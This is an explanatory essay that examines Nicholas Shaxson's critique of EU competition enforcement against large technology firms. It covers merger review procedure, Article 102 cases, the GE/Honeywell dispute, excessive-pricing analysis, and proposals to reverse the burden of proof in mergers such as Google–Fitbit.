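# Nicholas Shaxson's critique of EU competition policy toward Big Tech

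## Who Shaxson is and how EU competition law works

Nicholas Shaxson is a British journalist and author who argues that the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union, has let the largest American technology companies grow almost unchecked. He says the Commission abandoned a tougher tradition in the early 2000s for the "more economic approach", which judges each case by economic models of its likely effects, and has since approved almost every merger it has reviewed. He also says it has fined the companies sums they barely notice and avoided breaking them up. If he is right, giving the regulators new powers would change little, because the problem is how they think.

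### From oil to monopoly

Shaxson came to competition law late and from outside the field. He reported from Angola for Reuters and the *Financial Times* during the civil war of the early 1990s, and his first book, *Poisoned Wells* (2007), was about oil and politics in six African countries. In a farewell essay for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group against tax havens, Shaxson (2023) recalled being puzzled that many of these countries seemed poorer than they would have been without minerals. He argued that oil money enters at the top, so politicians fight over its distribution and neglect everything else. He added that oil pushes up local prices until farmers cannot compete with imports, and draws the best-educated people into the oil business or trades that depend on it.

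In 2006 John Christensen, a former economic adviser to the government of Jersey, persuaded Shaxson that tax havens were central to the world economy and that Britain and the United States were arguably the biggest of them. Shaxson joined the Tax Justice Network the next year and wrote *Treasure Islands* (2011), his best-known book. In Jersey, Christensen had seen offshore finance drive up property prices, draw talent away from farming and tourism, and corrupt local politics. Shaxson had seen many of the same problems in Angola. The two men called this the finance curse and published a report on it in 2013, which Shaxson followed with a book, *The Finance Curse*, in 2018. Its central claim is that finance helps an economy grow up to a point, beyond which more finance does harm. He has since conceded that academics have challenged this claim and that it is now more contested.

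Shaxson (2019) extended the same argument to monopoly in *If tax havens scare you, monopolies should too. And vice versa*, which describes how tax avoidance and monopoly reinforce each other. Tax avoidance raises the profits of the biggest firms, which can use them to buy competitors, and size makes it easier to move profits between countries and bully governments over tax. He described multinationals as controlling "choke points" in global supply chains, where they can force down what suppliers earn and push up what customers pay. He also argued that governments excuse both tax avoidance and mergers in the name of national "competitiveness", which for Shaxson means letting large companies take more from taxpayers and customers at home so that they do better abroad.

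Shaxson focused the essay on Europe because he thought too many people saw monopoly as an American problem. His evidence on Europe is weaker, since his most detailed figures concern the United States. He acknowledged that research on Europe was sparser and that the problem might be less extreme there, and he quoted the economist Thomas Philippon's verdict that Europe "is beating America at its own game".

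Shaxson also found a partner through the essay, the British competition lawyer Michelle Meagher. Barry Lynn, who directs the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, sent it to her in late 2020. In March 2021 the Tax Justice Network (2021) announced a newsletter, *The Counterbalance*, and said an organisation, the Balanced Economy Project, would follow. The Network provided much of the early support, and in May 2023 Shaxson left it to co-lead the new group, as Bou Mansour reported in *Nicholas Shaxson to lead new anti-monopoly organisation*. He stepped back in November 2024, explaining in the Balanced Economy Project's *Update from Nicholas Shaxson* that he was doing so to research and write, including a new book, and would keep contributing to *The Counterbalance*. He held a fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School for 2025–26. An author's note at ProMarket, a website on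 competition policy, says the book is about market power and gives 2026 as its year, but doesn't include a title or indicate how much the book will cover the EU. His criticism of the Commission appears in shorter pieces.

Shaxson wrote those pieces as a campaigner, and he is unusually open about his methods. In the farewell essay he wrote that the early Tax Justice Network had little detailed evidence beyond its own investigations and some basic measurements, and that this mattered less than having a coherent story. He advised campaigners to avoid disputes over treaty clauses, which accountants knew well, and to argue about fairness and democracy, leaving "the fine print" for later. He denied being against evidence, and he can point to results. Automatic exchange of financial information between countries and registers of companies' true owners were fringe proposals when the group took them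 up, and are now ordinary policy, though unevenly applied. But whether the Commission should have blocked a particular merger depends largely on details, so his figures and legal claims need checking one by one.

### Whose words are whose

Besides the essays of 2019 and 2023, the main text Shaxson wrote alone is *EU vs. US or People vs. Billionaires?* (2025), published in the American magazine *The Nation*. It states the critique most plainly. In a few paragraphs, it covers the consumer-welfare standard (the view that competition law should judge conduct and mergers by their effect on consumers), then mergers, fines and the case for breaking up Google.

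In the most detailed text, *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) examine how the Commission cleared Google's purchases of DoubleClick, an advertising-software company, and Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. They blame the clearances on industrial organisation, the branch of economics that models how firms compete and set prices and that supplies most expert evidence in competition cases. Shaxson and Rock summarised the paper in a post for Harvard, which also urged the Commission to block Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, then under review.

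Views in *The Counterbalance* need more careful attribution because they are not always Shaxson's alone. Its second issue, which Tax Research UK (2021) reposted, uses "we" when it calls breakups an essential and under-used tool, so that opinion belongs to the editors jointly. The same issue tells the story of Richard Allen, a British record seller whose mail-order business collapsed after rivals used a tax loophole in the Channel Islands to undercut him. Allen makes the often apt comparison of Amazon to a Dungeon Master, the referee in a role-playing game, but one who also has a stake in the game as a player.

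The Balanced Economy Project also signed letters and submissions to the Commission. Those from before November 2024 show what a group Shaxson helped lead was willing to ask for, but not that he chose the wording or agreed with every request. The group's later statements are not evidence of his views, even where they seem to match them.

### How the Commission reviews a merger

The Commission polices large companies at two moments. Merger control lets it stop a deal before the companies combine; Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty lets it act against a dominant company that has already abused its position. (It also pursues cartels and unlawful state subsidies.)

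The European Commission reviews a merger only if the companies are big enough. Under the main test in the EU's 2004 Merger Regulation, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have EU turnover of more than €250 million. A lower set of thresholds covers deals with substantial sales in at least three member states. If every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, that country's competition authority normally reviews the deal instead.

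Turnover is a poor measure of a young technology company, which may be promising but have few sales. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 without a Commission review, and Blankertz and colleagues count only four such reviews among more than 250 Google acquisitions. National authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission. But in September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that they cannot refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The Commission had hoped to use such referrals against purchases of promising start-ups. Blankertz and colleagues doubt that lower turnover thresholds would help much as long as officials assess deals with the same economic tools.

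Companies usually talk to officials for weeks or months before they file a merger notification. Once the notification is complete, the Commission has 25 working days for an initial review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions. During this time it questions customers, suppliers and competitors. Most deals are approved at this stage. If officials still have serious doubts, they open a second phase of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125. The companies may not complete the deal during the review.

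Throughout the review, the Commission assesses whether the merger would "significantly impede effective competition", and it bears the burden of proof. If it thinks in the second phase that the merger would do so, it sends the companies a statement of objections. The companies can see the evidence, reply in writing, ask for a hearing and offer remedies, such as selling a division or keeping a product open to rivals. The Commission then approves the merger, approves it with conditions or prohibits it, and the companies can challenge the decision in court. Some companies withdraw when they expect a prohibition, so a count of formal prohibitions, such as the 15 in over 7,000 notifications that Shaxson cites, leaves out deals abandoned during review.

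### How an Article 102 case runs

Article 102 allows a company to win and keep most of a market, provided that it does not abuse its dominant position. Shaxson objects to this starting point: "Much better, though, would simply be to tackle 'dominant position.'" He argues that once a company is dominant, it may be too late to control the abuses that follow. His objection is to the treaty itself, which long predates the more economic approach, so officials could not resolve it by enforcing Article 102 more strictly.

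Abuses can be exclusionary or exploitative. An exclusionary abuse shuts out rivals, as when a company ties a product that customers need to one they could buy elsewhere. An exploitative abuse harms customers or suppliers directly, most obviously through excessive prices. The Commission has mostly pursued exclusionary abuses. Blankertz, Davies and colleagues, writing with Shaxson, count ten excessive-pricing cases that it has decided since 2000. This is partly because of the legal test for excessive pricing, which the law firm Jones Day (2017) described when the Commission opened a case against the drug company Aspen over its cancer medicines. The Commission must first prove dominance, then find the level at which the price became excessive by comparing it with the company's costs and the product's "economic value". The Aspen case ended in 2021 when the company promised to cut its prices,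 without a finding that it had broken the law.

A case can begin with a complaint or on the Commission's own initiative. Officials demand documents and may search a company's offices. If they find enough evidence, they open formal proceedings and later send a statement of objections. The company reads the file, replies and can ask for a hearing. The Commission consults a committee of national competition authorities before it decides. Unlike merger reviews, these cases have no fixed deadline.

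The company can then appeal to the General Court, which examines the facts and the law and can change the fine. After that, it can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The process can take many years. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained in November 2009 that Google was pushing it down the search results. The Commission opened proceedings in 2010, sent its objections in 2015 and decided against Google in 2017. The General Court largely upheld that decision in 2021 and the Court of Justice did so in September 2024, almost fifteen years after the complaint.

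When the Commission finds an abuse, it orders the company to stop and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose a behavioural remedy, an order to change conduct, or a structural remedy, an order to sell or separate part of the business. Under the regulation that has governed these cases since 2004, the Commission may impose a structural remedy only if it can show that no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or that an equally effective one would burden the company more. The Commission can also close a case by making a company's own promises binding, as it did with Aspen, or order temporary measures while an urgent case continues. Since 2022, the Digital Markets Act has also set fixed obligations for the largest platforms, which apply without proof of an abuse.

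### Who decides

The Commission's competition department, DG COMP, investigates cases. It answers to the commissioner for competition, and the full college of commissioners, one from each member state, adopts the most important decisions. Margrethe Vestager of Denmark was competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024, and Teresa Ribera of Spain has held the post since December 2024. Joaquín Almunia served between Neelie Kroes and Vestager, from 2010 to 2014, although Shaxson's 2019 essay calls Vestager Kroes's successor. DG COMP also has a Chief Economist, a post created in the reforms of the early 2000s. Blankertz and colleagues treat it as one of the channels through which industrial organisation gained influence.

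These officials have more direct power than their American counterparts. The US Justice Department has to persuade a judge before it can block a merger or split a company, whereas the Commission decides for itself and defends the decision afterwards. Shaxson concludes that Europe has enough power and that its leaders lack "political spine". But courts can annul the Commission's decisions. In 2022 the General Court annulled its €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel, mainly because of gaps in the economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling two years later. Officials may rely on economic models because they have absorbed the outlook of the consultants Shaxson complains about, or because they expect to lose in court without the models.

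## The case against the consumer-welfare standard

Shaxson argues that the Commission relies on economic models because American officials pushed them on Europe after a quarrel over jet engines. He says companies have used the models to defend mergers and high prices ever since. The models could favour large firms whoever brought them to Brussels, so his history and his complaint need to be tested separately.

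### The Chicago School and early Europe

In *The Nation*, Shaxson begins with the United States after the Second World War, when strong antitrust enforcement coincided with fast, widely shared growth. In the 1980s, he writes, a branch of the Chicago School, a free-market movement among economists and lawyers, taught regulators to ignore concentrated power and workers' rights and look only at consumers and "efficiency" as economists measured it. The Chicago writers thought bigger companies were more efficient, so they expected consumers to gain from mergers.

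This account conflates a goal with a theory. In *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School* (2023), Glick and Bush separate the consumer-welfare standard, a view of what antitrust law is for, from the Chicago School's economic theory, which held that much of the conduct previously thought anticompetitive was efficient. An official can accept the standard and reject the theory, since someone who cares only about consumers may still find that a merger will raise prices. Some of Shaxson's evidence against lenient economists therefore doesn't count against the standard itself.

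Shaxson writes that Europe "held its nerve" for a while because the people who drafted its treaties remembered how concentrated industry had supported Hitler. But *Time for a paradigm shift?* (Wood, Gallasch and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote later the same year, says that European states often tolerated highly concentrated industries for a long time, and that the consumer-welfare standard mainly pushed social and industrial policy out of competition decisions. The Commission also blocked only 18 of more than 2,000 mergers between 1990 and June 2002, according to European Sources Online's *Monti vows to iron out errors after Airtours merger ruling*.

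### What the court said about GE/Honeywell

In July 2001, the Commission blocked a merger between General Electric, which made jet engines, and Honeywell, which made smaller engines, cockpit electronics and other aircraft systems. Kolasky pointed out in *GE/Honeywell* (2002) that the Commission had never before prohibited a merger of two American firms that the US authorities had cleared. He was then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division and had earlier advised Honeywell on the deal.

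Shaxson says the Commission feared that the merged company would exploit Europeans unfairly, but the Commission's main argument was less direct. GE could sell engines and Honeywell's electronics as a package that rivals selling only one of the two could not match. It could also use the financial strength of its aircraft-leasing business to win sales for Honeywell. Rivals would lose business and might leave the market, after which customers would face higher prices and worse products. This harm would come only after several steps, and American officials objected that the first was discounts for customers.

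The two sides also disagreed about how big GE was. The Commission put GE's share of outstanding orders for large commercial aircraft engines at 65%. Kolasky replied that a third of GE's share came from a single contract for the Boeing 737, and that GE had won only 42% of new orders in the first months of 2001.

The companies appealed to the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. In *General Electric Company v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the judges upheld the ban because a prohibition stands if the merger would harm competition in even one affected market. FlightGlobal's *Landmark decision on Europe's 2001 block of GE-Honeywell deal* lists three such markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for business jets, and small marine gas turbines. But the judges also found "manifest errors" in the theories about packages and financial strength. According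 to WilmerHale's *Antitrust Update* (2005), they rejected the Commission's reasoning on large commercial engines and avionics, the most disputed markets in the case.

Shaxson is right to defend the ban, but it survived on ordinary grounds that a believer in consumer welfare could also accept. The theory that failed, in which a powerful company uses its hold on one market to take another, was closer to his concerns. The judges left room for such theories but demanded solid evidence that the company would behave as the Commission predicted. Goodman, a partner at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, concluded that the Commission would be less likely to block such mergers in future. That matters for technology companies, which often buy firms that do not compete with them directly.

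### Why the Commission changed course

American officials really were angry about the ban. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill called it "off the wall", and Fox (2007), in *GE/Honeywell*, describes how US antitrust officials scolded their European counterparts in public and later took credit for making EU law look more American. The Justice Department sent the OECD a paper defending its view, and Kolasky urged both sides to converge on principles that gave efficiency a "central role". All this was open persuasion. Shaxson goes further and says the aim was to let American multinationals exploit Europeans more easily, but he cites no document showing that motive.

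The timing also fits poorly with Shaxson's account. Competition Policy International's *CPI Antitrust Chronicle* (2019) dates the more economic approach to the 1990s, before GE/Honeywell. Mario Monti, an economist, became competition commissioner in 1999. By January 2002 the Commission had already published a discussion paper on merger reform, which Bannerman examined in *The future of EU competition policy* (2002), a pamphlet for a London think tank. In its foreword, the law firm Freshfields said its clients wanted a professional and timely process, so American officials were not the only people pressing for change.

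Then the Commission lost three merger cases in court within five months. In June 2002 the Court of First Instance overturned its ban on the travel company Airtours buying First Choice. In October the court overturned its bans on two more mergers, one between the electrical-equipment makers Schneider and Legrand and the other between the packaging companies Tetra Laval and Sidel. The Centre for European Reform's *A credible competition process* reported that the judges found "several obvious errors, omissions and contradictions" in the economic reasoning on Schneider. The Irish Times' *Monti promises to overhaul EU merger policy after series of defeats* reported that Monti admitted the Commission's record was now "less glorious" and promised to win back trust. He introduced internal peer review of merger cases and created the post of chief economist, which went to Lars-Hendrik Röller in 2003.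 New merger rules and guidelines followed in 2004.

Anne Witt's *The More Economic Approach to EU Antitrust Law* (2016) gives several causes for the shift, including the court defeats, Monti's convictions and the exchange of ideas between competition authorities. The defeats are the best-documented reason for the reforms of 2002 to 2004, though American persuasion may well have influenced their content. Shaxson leaves the judges out of his account in *The Nation*, which makes the shift look easier to reverse than it is. A new commissioner would still have to satisfy them.

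### Whether EU law looks only at prices

Defenders of the Commission reply that EU law has never been only about consumer prices. Dunne, in *Fairness and the Challenge of Making Markets Work Better* (2020), points out that the treaties refer to "fair competition" and forbid unfair prices and trading conditions. She also quotes the legal refrain that the rules protect the structure of the market and "competition as such". Even the consumer-welfare standard covers more than price. Deutscher, in *Reshaping Digital Competition* (2022), describes its goal as lower prices, better quality, new products or wider choice. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, also says that choice, innovation and quality count.

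Shaxson and his co-authors partly accept this. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the EU considers innovation and quality, but say that authorities rarely analyse them as rigorously as price and output. Caffarra (2025), an economist and former consultant, also saw little change in practice. She wrote in *Europe's Do Something Moment* that while American enforcers were rethinking antitrust, Europe "by and large did its traditional thing". Dunne, however, finds a real move toward fairness in the Commission's cases under Vestager, and doubts the Commission's insistence that fairness and the more economic approach are compatible.

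The consumer-welfare standard does not always help large companies. Silicon Continent's *What Draghi Gets Wrong* defends EU competition policy partly because Europeans pay less for telecoms. It responds to Mario Draghi's complaint, in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, that low prices had cut operators' profits. The standard is weaker when the product is free and the harm is lost privacy or fewer new products, which officials find much harder to measure than prices.

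### How a model can favour the company that pays for it

Shaxson complains that economists can choose the assumptions that produce the answer their client wants. Suppose, in a simple merger model, that two similar firms each keep 40% of their revenue after variable costs, and one in five of the customers who leave either firm goes to the other. After a merger, the combined company would keep those customers, so it could profit from charging more. The size of the predicted price increase depends on how economists assume customers would respond to higher prices.

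If m is the margin and D is the share of departing customers who switch to the other firm, the predicted price rise with straight-line demand is mD ÷ [2(1 − D)], or 5%. If the modeller instead assumes that a 1% price rise always drives away the same percentage of customers, the prediction is mD ÷ (1 − m − D), or 20%, from the same margins and switching. An economist working for the merging firms therefore has a reason to prefer straight-line demand, since it predicts a smaller price rise.

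The Commission's economists can choose the steeper prediction, so flexibility alone does not favour companies. Simplifying a model can also bias it in either direction. Shaxson and his co-authors criticise models in which rival firms leave their prices unchanged after a merger. Such a model understates the harm if rivals raise their prices too, as they often do, but overstates it if they respond with better products. Companies gain their advantage mainly from money and the burden of proof, because they can pay for many more studies and the Commission has to answer them.

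Tommaso Valletti, the Commission's chief competition economist from 2016 to 2019, described this when Shaxson interviewed him for The Counterbalance's *The European System of Monopoly* (2021). He said consultants "bombard" officials with possible benefits of a merger, which officials then have to disprove even when they know the benefits will not matter. He said three firms, Compass Lexecon, Charles River Associates and RBB, dominated the business, but that large law firms were the real gatekeepers and told the economists what to argue. When he asked an academic working for the chipmaker Qualcomm whether a different assumption would change his result, a lawyer told the academic not to answer. Valletti had a team of about 30 and thought Google, Facebook and Amazon could each put hundreds of people on a case.

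This is one official's account, without a reply from the firms, though he did say that not everything they do is bad. It also complicates Shaxson's attack on industrial organisation, because Valletti specialises in that field and his team used economic analysis to argue that the Dow–DuPont and Bayer–Monsanto mergers could reduce innovation in farm chemicals. He complained that the companies' side then paid academics to undermine the work. Valletti partly blamed the Commission's own culture, in which fear of losing in court discouraged new approaches. He also thought Europe had done somewhat better than the United States, with more active regulators and less concentrated markets.

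### The dispute over Fiona Scott Morton

In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale and former Obama administration official, for Valletti's old post. Georg Riekeles set out the case against her in the European Policy Centre's *After the Scott Morton storm, the fight is on for Big Tech* (2023). The Commission normally reserves the job for EU citizens but had waived this requirement in the advertisement. She had recently advised Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so conflict-of-interest rules would have kept her off important technology cases and work on the Digital Markets Act. Riekeles also alleged that she had argued against breakups without disclosing payments from large technology companies.

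Her defenders saw the opposition, which French President Emmanuel Macron had joined, as nationalist. One member of the European Parliament called it "nationalist crap", and *The Economist* presented the dispute as one between an open vision of Europe and an insular one. Even Riekeles thought her academic qualifications outstanding. She had also co-written papers in 2020 explaining how American authorities could bring antitrust cases against Google and Facebook.

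Scott Morton declined the job in July 2023. The Balanced Economy Project's *The Scott Morton Affair*, published while Shaxson co-led the group, called the outcome a "democratic victory" and described her outlook as "rather pro-monopoly". That description fits badly with her papers on Google and Facebook. The objection about her clients was stronger, since a chief economist who has to recuse herself from the biggest technology cases is of limited use. The Commission needs people who understand the companies' arguments, and many of them have worked for the companies, but it had previously recruited Valletti from academia.

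### Excessive prices and company accounts

If competition law exists to protect consumers, the Commission should at least act when a dominant company overcharges them. In a 2025 ProMarket article, Blankertz, Davies, Shaxson and colleagues argue that it almost never does. Only one of the ten cases they count ended with a conclusive finding, against Deutsche Post in 2001, and the fine was a "symbolic" €1,000. In 2011 Standard & Poor's promised to cut its prices, and Aspen later made a similar promise. The Commission rejected most of the complaints.

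These figures show neglect, but because the count begins in 2000, they cannot show that the more economic approach reduced the number of cases. The article also blames an old assumption among officials that companies can exploit customers only after shutting out rivals. The Commission has published extensive guidance on exclusionary abuses and none on exploitative ones, although most of the examples of abuse in Article 102 are exploitative.

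The article's main theoretical charge is that industrial organisation treats the price a monopolist charges as the fair one. This charge is wrong. As Wood and colleagues, writing with Shaxson, correctly explain, the textbook view is that a monopolist restricts output and charges more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Suppose each unit costs €20 to make, and buyers would take 100 units if the product were free and one fewer for every euro on the price. Competition would push the price down to €20. A monopolist would charge €60 and sell half as many, and any student of the subject could identify the €40 difference between price and marginal cost. The article is more convincing about real cases, where companies do not record marginal cost, so economists have to estimate it and can argue about the result.

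The paper proposes starting instead from audited company accounts. If a company uses €10 billion of capital and investors in similarly risky businesses expect a 9% return, it needs to earn €900 million a year. A profit of €3 billion would exceed that by €2.1 billion. Investigators can then check whether the gap has lasted for years and whether comparable companies have one, or compare prices over time and between countries. The Commission has already done some of this, finding that Aspen's prices exceeded its costs by almost 300% on average.

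Most people pay nothing for Facebook or Instagram, so a comparison of price with cost finds no overcharge, but an analysis of Meta's profits could point to other harms. Meta's 2024 accounts show an operating profit of $69 billion on revenue of about $165 billion, a margin of 42%. That could mean that advertisers pay too much, or that users give up more personal data than they would if they had good alternatives. The accounts don't show which explanation is right, and Article 102 requires proof of an unfair price or unfair terms. Profit analysis is therefore more useful for helping officials decide where to look than for proving an abuse.

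Allocating costs is a serious difficulty. Meta's social apps made an operating profit of $87 billion in 2024, a margin of about 54%, while its virtual-reality division lost nearly $18 billion. Whether the apps' users and advertisers should count as paying for virtual reality is a matter of judgement, which Meta's economists could contest. Accountants also treat most research as an immediate expense rather than an investment, which makes a technology company's capital look smaller and its return look higher.

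High profits may also be the reward for a good invention. Deutscher describes the view, long influential in antitrust, that large firms must be able to recover what they spend on innovation. Investors who back ten risky companies need the one that succeeds to earn far more than a normal return, so a regulator who examines only the survivor will overestimate its excess profit. Comparing companies with similar risks helps correct for this. The innovation defence also becomes less persuasive when profits stay high for many years without attracting serious competitors. But share prices, which the article also recommends as evidence, reflect hopes for future inventions as well as market power.

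### When more output is harmful

Wood and colleagues question an assumption left unchallenged in the pricing article, that consumers gain when companies sell more. In textbook theory, a monopoly raises prices and cuts sales, which should benefit public health when the product is tobacco, alcohol or ultra-processed food. Wood and colleagues argue that in practice dominant companies increase demand by spending their profits on marketing and lobbying. Six food, drink and gambling companies spent more than $33 billion on marketing in 2023.

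Wood and colleagues' main example is beer. The four largest brewers' share of world revenue rose from about 49% in 2000 to nearly 63% in 2020, largely through mergers by AB InBev. But world beer sales grew more slowly than the population, from 186 billion litres in 2009 to 198 billion in 2023, so the average person drank less. Wood and colleagues respond that people might have drunk even less if the big brewers had been weaker, which is possible, but the sales figures do not show it.

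The beer example is better evidence that competition policy and health policy can conflict. When the Commission approved AB InBev's purchase of SABMiller in 2016, on condition that SABMiller sold most of its European business, Vestager warned that even a small rise in beer prices could hurt consumers. A year earlier the Court of Justice had accepted that Scotland's minimum alcohol price could reduce drinking. Wood and colleagues want authorities to count such health effects, and suggest using Article 102 against dominant companies that push the costs of illness onto the public. But in 2019 the Commission fined AB InBev €200 million for keeping cheaper beer out of Belgium, and an official with a duty to protect health would have had a reason to allow that restriction. Under a wider standard the Commission would have to choose between cheap beer and less drinking, and the companies' economists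 would have to model health effects too.

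## Merger control and the burden of proof

Shaxson writes that the Commission has blocked only 15 of more than 7,000 notified mergers, or 0.2%, since new guidelines took effect in 2004. The count is correct. The first of the 15 prohibitions was a Portuguese energy merger in December 2004, and the last was Booking's purchase of the flight-booking company eTraveli in September 2023. The Commission receives roughly 250 to 400 notifications a year, which comes to about 7,000 over the period. Three of the 15 blocked deals were airline mergers, two were stock exchange mergers, and none was a purchase by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft.

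The rate has also fallen, from about 0.9% between 1990 and mid-2002. That fits Shaxson's view that the reforms made the Commission more lenient, though judges eventually overturned four of the 18 bans from those years. The main turnover thresholds have stayed the same since 1990, so inflation brings more small deals under review that nobody would want to block.

### What the 0.2% leaves out

Most notified mergers are harmless. The Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed in the past ten years and cleared 95% without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). That leaves about 4% approved with conditions, or roughly twenty times the share it blocked. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery is a recent example.

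Other companies drop their deals before the Commission decides. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024, after the Commission objected that Amazon could make rival vacuum cleaners harder to find in its online store. A month earlier, Adobe had abandoned its $20 billion purchase of the design-software company Figma because the Commission and the British authority both objected. Neither deal is among the 15.

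A fairer test is how often the Commission blocks a merger once it has serious doubts. It opens a second-phase investigation into about eight such mergers a year and has blocked roughly one in eleven of them. In a 2021 interview with Shaxson for The Counterbalance, Valletti estimated more loosely that of about 400 mergers notified each year, perhaps 30 are examined in depth, perhaps 15 are changed by remedies and often none are blocked. His 30 probably includes mergers that officials examined closely in the first phase.

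Valletti complained that the Commission had blocked nothing in the almost two years since he left. By the time Shaxson wrote in 2025, it had blocked three more deals: a merger of the shipbuilders Hyundai and Daewoo, Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail, and Booking's purchase of eTraveli. It withdrew the Illumina ban after losing in the Court of Justice in 2024.

Valletti also said that the five largest technology companies had bought more than 1,000 firms in 20 years, that no authority had blocked any of these purchases, and that 97% had never been reviewed. Britain later made Facebook's owner, Meta, sell Giphy, a library of animated images. The 97% figure is alarming, but it reflects the turnover thresholds more than the economic models, which officials use only once a review begins.

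Prohibition rates are poor evidence of leniency, since companies avoid proposing deals that their lawyers expect to fail. Outcomes after approval are more useful. In September 2026 the European Commission published a study by the economists Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs. According to the Commission, they used patents and company accounts to compare merging firms and their rivals with similar companies elsewhere. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a blog post for the consumer group BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) reported that across almost 4,000 approved mergers, patents weighted by how often other patents cited them fell by around 18% over five years, while markups and profits rose by about 3% to 5%. Stiebale and Szücs concluded that enforcement had "likely not been too strict".

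This supports Shaxson better than his own statistic does. But the mergers go back to 1990, so the study doesn't show that the 2004 reforms were to blame. We also can't tell from an average which deals the Commission should have stopped. Companies may also buy others because they are running out of ideas, in which case their patents would have fallen even without a merger. Comparing them with similar firms only partly corrects for this.

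### How Google got DoubleClick

Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2007. Google sold advertisements beside its search results and placed others on outside websites. DoubleClick made software that websites used to choose which advertisements to show and that advertisers used to manage their campaigns. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in November 2007 and approved the deal without conditions in March 2008.

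Shaxson calls the approval of Google's acquisition of DoubleClick one of the most dangerous because DoubleClick became a key part of Google's adtech business, which now serves both websites and advertisers and runs the auctions between them. He quotes a Google executive who compared the arrangement to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

Officials did consider whether Google could use DoubleClick to shut out other advertising companies. They decided it could not, mainly because customers could switch to competing software from Microsoft and others. This prediction turned out badly. Microsoft had just paid about $6 billion for aQuantive, which owned one of DoubleClick's main competitors. In 2012 Microsoft wrote off almost all of it, and it later sold the software to Facebook.

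The 2004 guidelines that Shaxson blames as "newly lax" cover mergers between competitors, but Google and DoubleClick mostly did different things. The Commission adopted its guidelines for mergers like theirs only in November 2007, during the investigation. Shaxson's criticism of the decision itself is stronger, because Google was already testing its own software for websites and officials could have asked why it needed to buy DoubleClick's.

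### Making Google prove its case

Valletti proposed in an interview that officials should presume against any merger by a "super-big" firm, which could then try to prove that the merger was the only way to achieve the benefits it promised. The newsletter The Counterbalance endorsed this reversed burden of proof in its editors' joint voice, calling it a "big, meaty solution" that could help overturn the power of gatekeepers. It added that the change could have helped when Britain let Uber buy Autocab, which makes booking software for taxi firms.

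His example was Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, which the Commission approved in December 2020. Under the existing rules, officials had to show that the deal would probably impede competition significantly. Their main concerns were that Google could use Fitbit's health data to strengthen its hold on advertising, cut off other companies' access to that data, and make rival watches work less well with Android phones. Google promised that for ten years it would keep European users' Fitbit data out of its advertising business, maintain other companies' access to the data, and keep Android open to rival watches. To block the deal, the Commission would have had to prove that it was harmful even with these promises.

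Under Valletti's rule, officials would have needed to show only that Google was large enough for the presumption to apply. Google would then have had to prove that it could not develop the same products itself, and that the benefits would be lost if Fitbit stayed independent or was sold to a less powerful buyer. "It is beyond my comprehension," Valletti said. "Show me." Google's budgets and estimated development times for its own watches would have become central evidence. Valletti's best argument is that companies have this information and the authorities don't, so companies should have a reason to provide it.

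The rule would make the most difference when serious harm is possible but unlikely. Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice* describes the current standard, which requires the Commission to show that harm is "more likely than not". Suppose a merger has a 30% chance of costing consumers €10 billion and a 70% chance of saving them €1 billion. Consumers would lose €2.3 billion on average, but the Commission could not block the merger. A presumption against the largest firms would allow the Commission to block it, though seven out of ten such mergers would have helped consumers.

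BEUC's *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) asks for a milder rule than Valletti's. In cases involving dominant companies or highly concentrated markets, the companies would have to show that their merger does not harm competition. Valletti's wording would require them to show a benefit that they could get in no other way. If Google bought a chain of bakeries, it could easily show that the purchase was harmless, but it would struggle to name such a benefit.

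### What could go wrong

The presumption could become a ban in practice. The Commission has long been able to approve a harmful merger if its benefits outweigh the harm, but it has never done so, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). When Airbus and Air France proposed a joint venture to maintain aircraft parts, officials found some of the promised savings plausible but could not verify them during the first phase. They approved the venture because they had no competition concerns, whereas Google, facing a presumption of harm, would have had to prove its merger's benefits.

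Valletti would accept that drawback, since he thinks very large companies gain nothing from further concentration. BEUC quotes an OECD review of research that found efficiencies "hardly ever materialise" after mergers between competitors. But Google and Fitbit mostly made products that people use together, so savings and improvements from their merger were more plausible. Google had also offered software for watches since 2014 without seriously threatening Apple. It could have presented this as proof that it needed Fitbit, while Valletti could have replied that a company with so much money should keep trying. He did not explain how hard a company would have to try before it could enter a market by buying another company.

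Start-ups could also lose buyers. Investors often hope to sell to a large technology company, and may put in less money if the law makes such sales difficult. Press reports named Facebook as the other main bidder for Fitbit, so a rule against acquisitions by the largest companies might have left Fitbit's shareholders with a much lower price. However, some founders who could not sell to Google might build companies that compete with it. Valletti wants this outcome, but it is harder to predict than the investors' losses.

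The Merger Regulation, as the courts interpret it, requires the Commission to prove harm, so the Commission cannot reverse the burden of proof simply by rewriting its guidelines. National governments would have to agree unanimously to amend the Regulation, and some of them have been asking for mergers to be made easier.

Reversing the burden of proof would not help with deals that nobody reviews, either. Since the Illumina ruling, the Commission has relied on national authorities that can "call in" small deals and refer them to it, but Slaughter and May's *A new approach to competition policy* reports a court challenge to this route too. The General Court has, however, confirmed that Luxembourg, which has no merger review of its own, can refer deals to the Commission.

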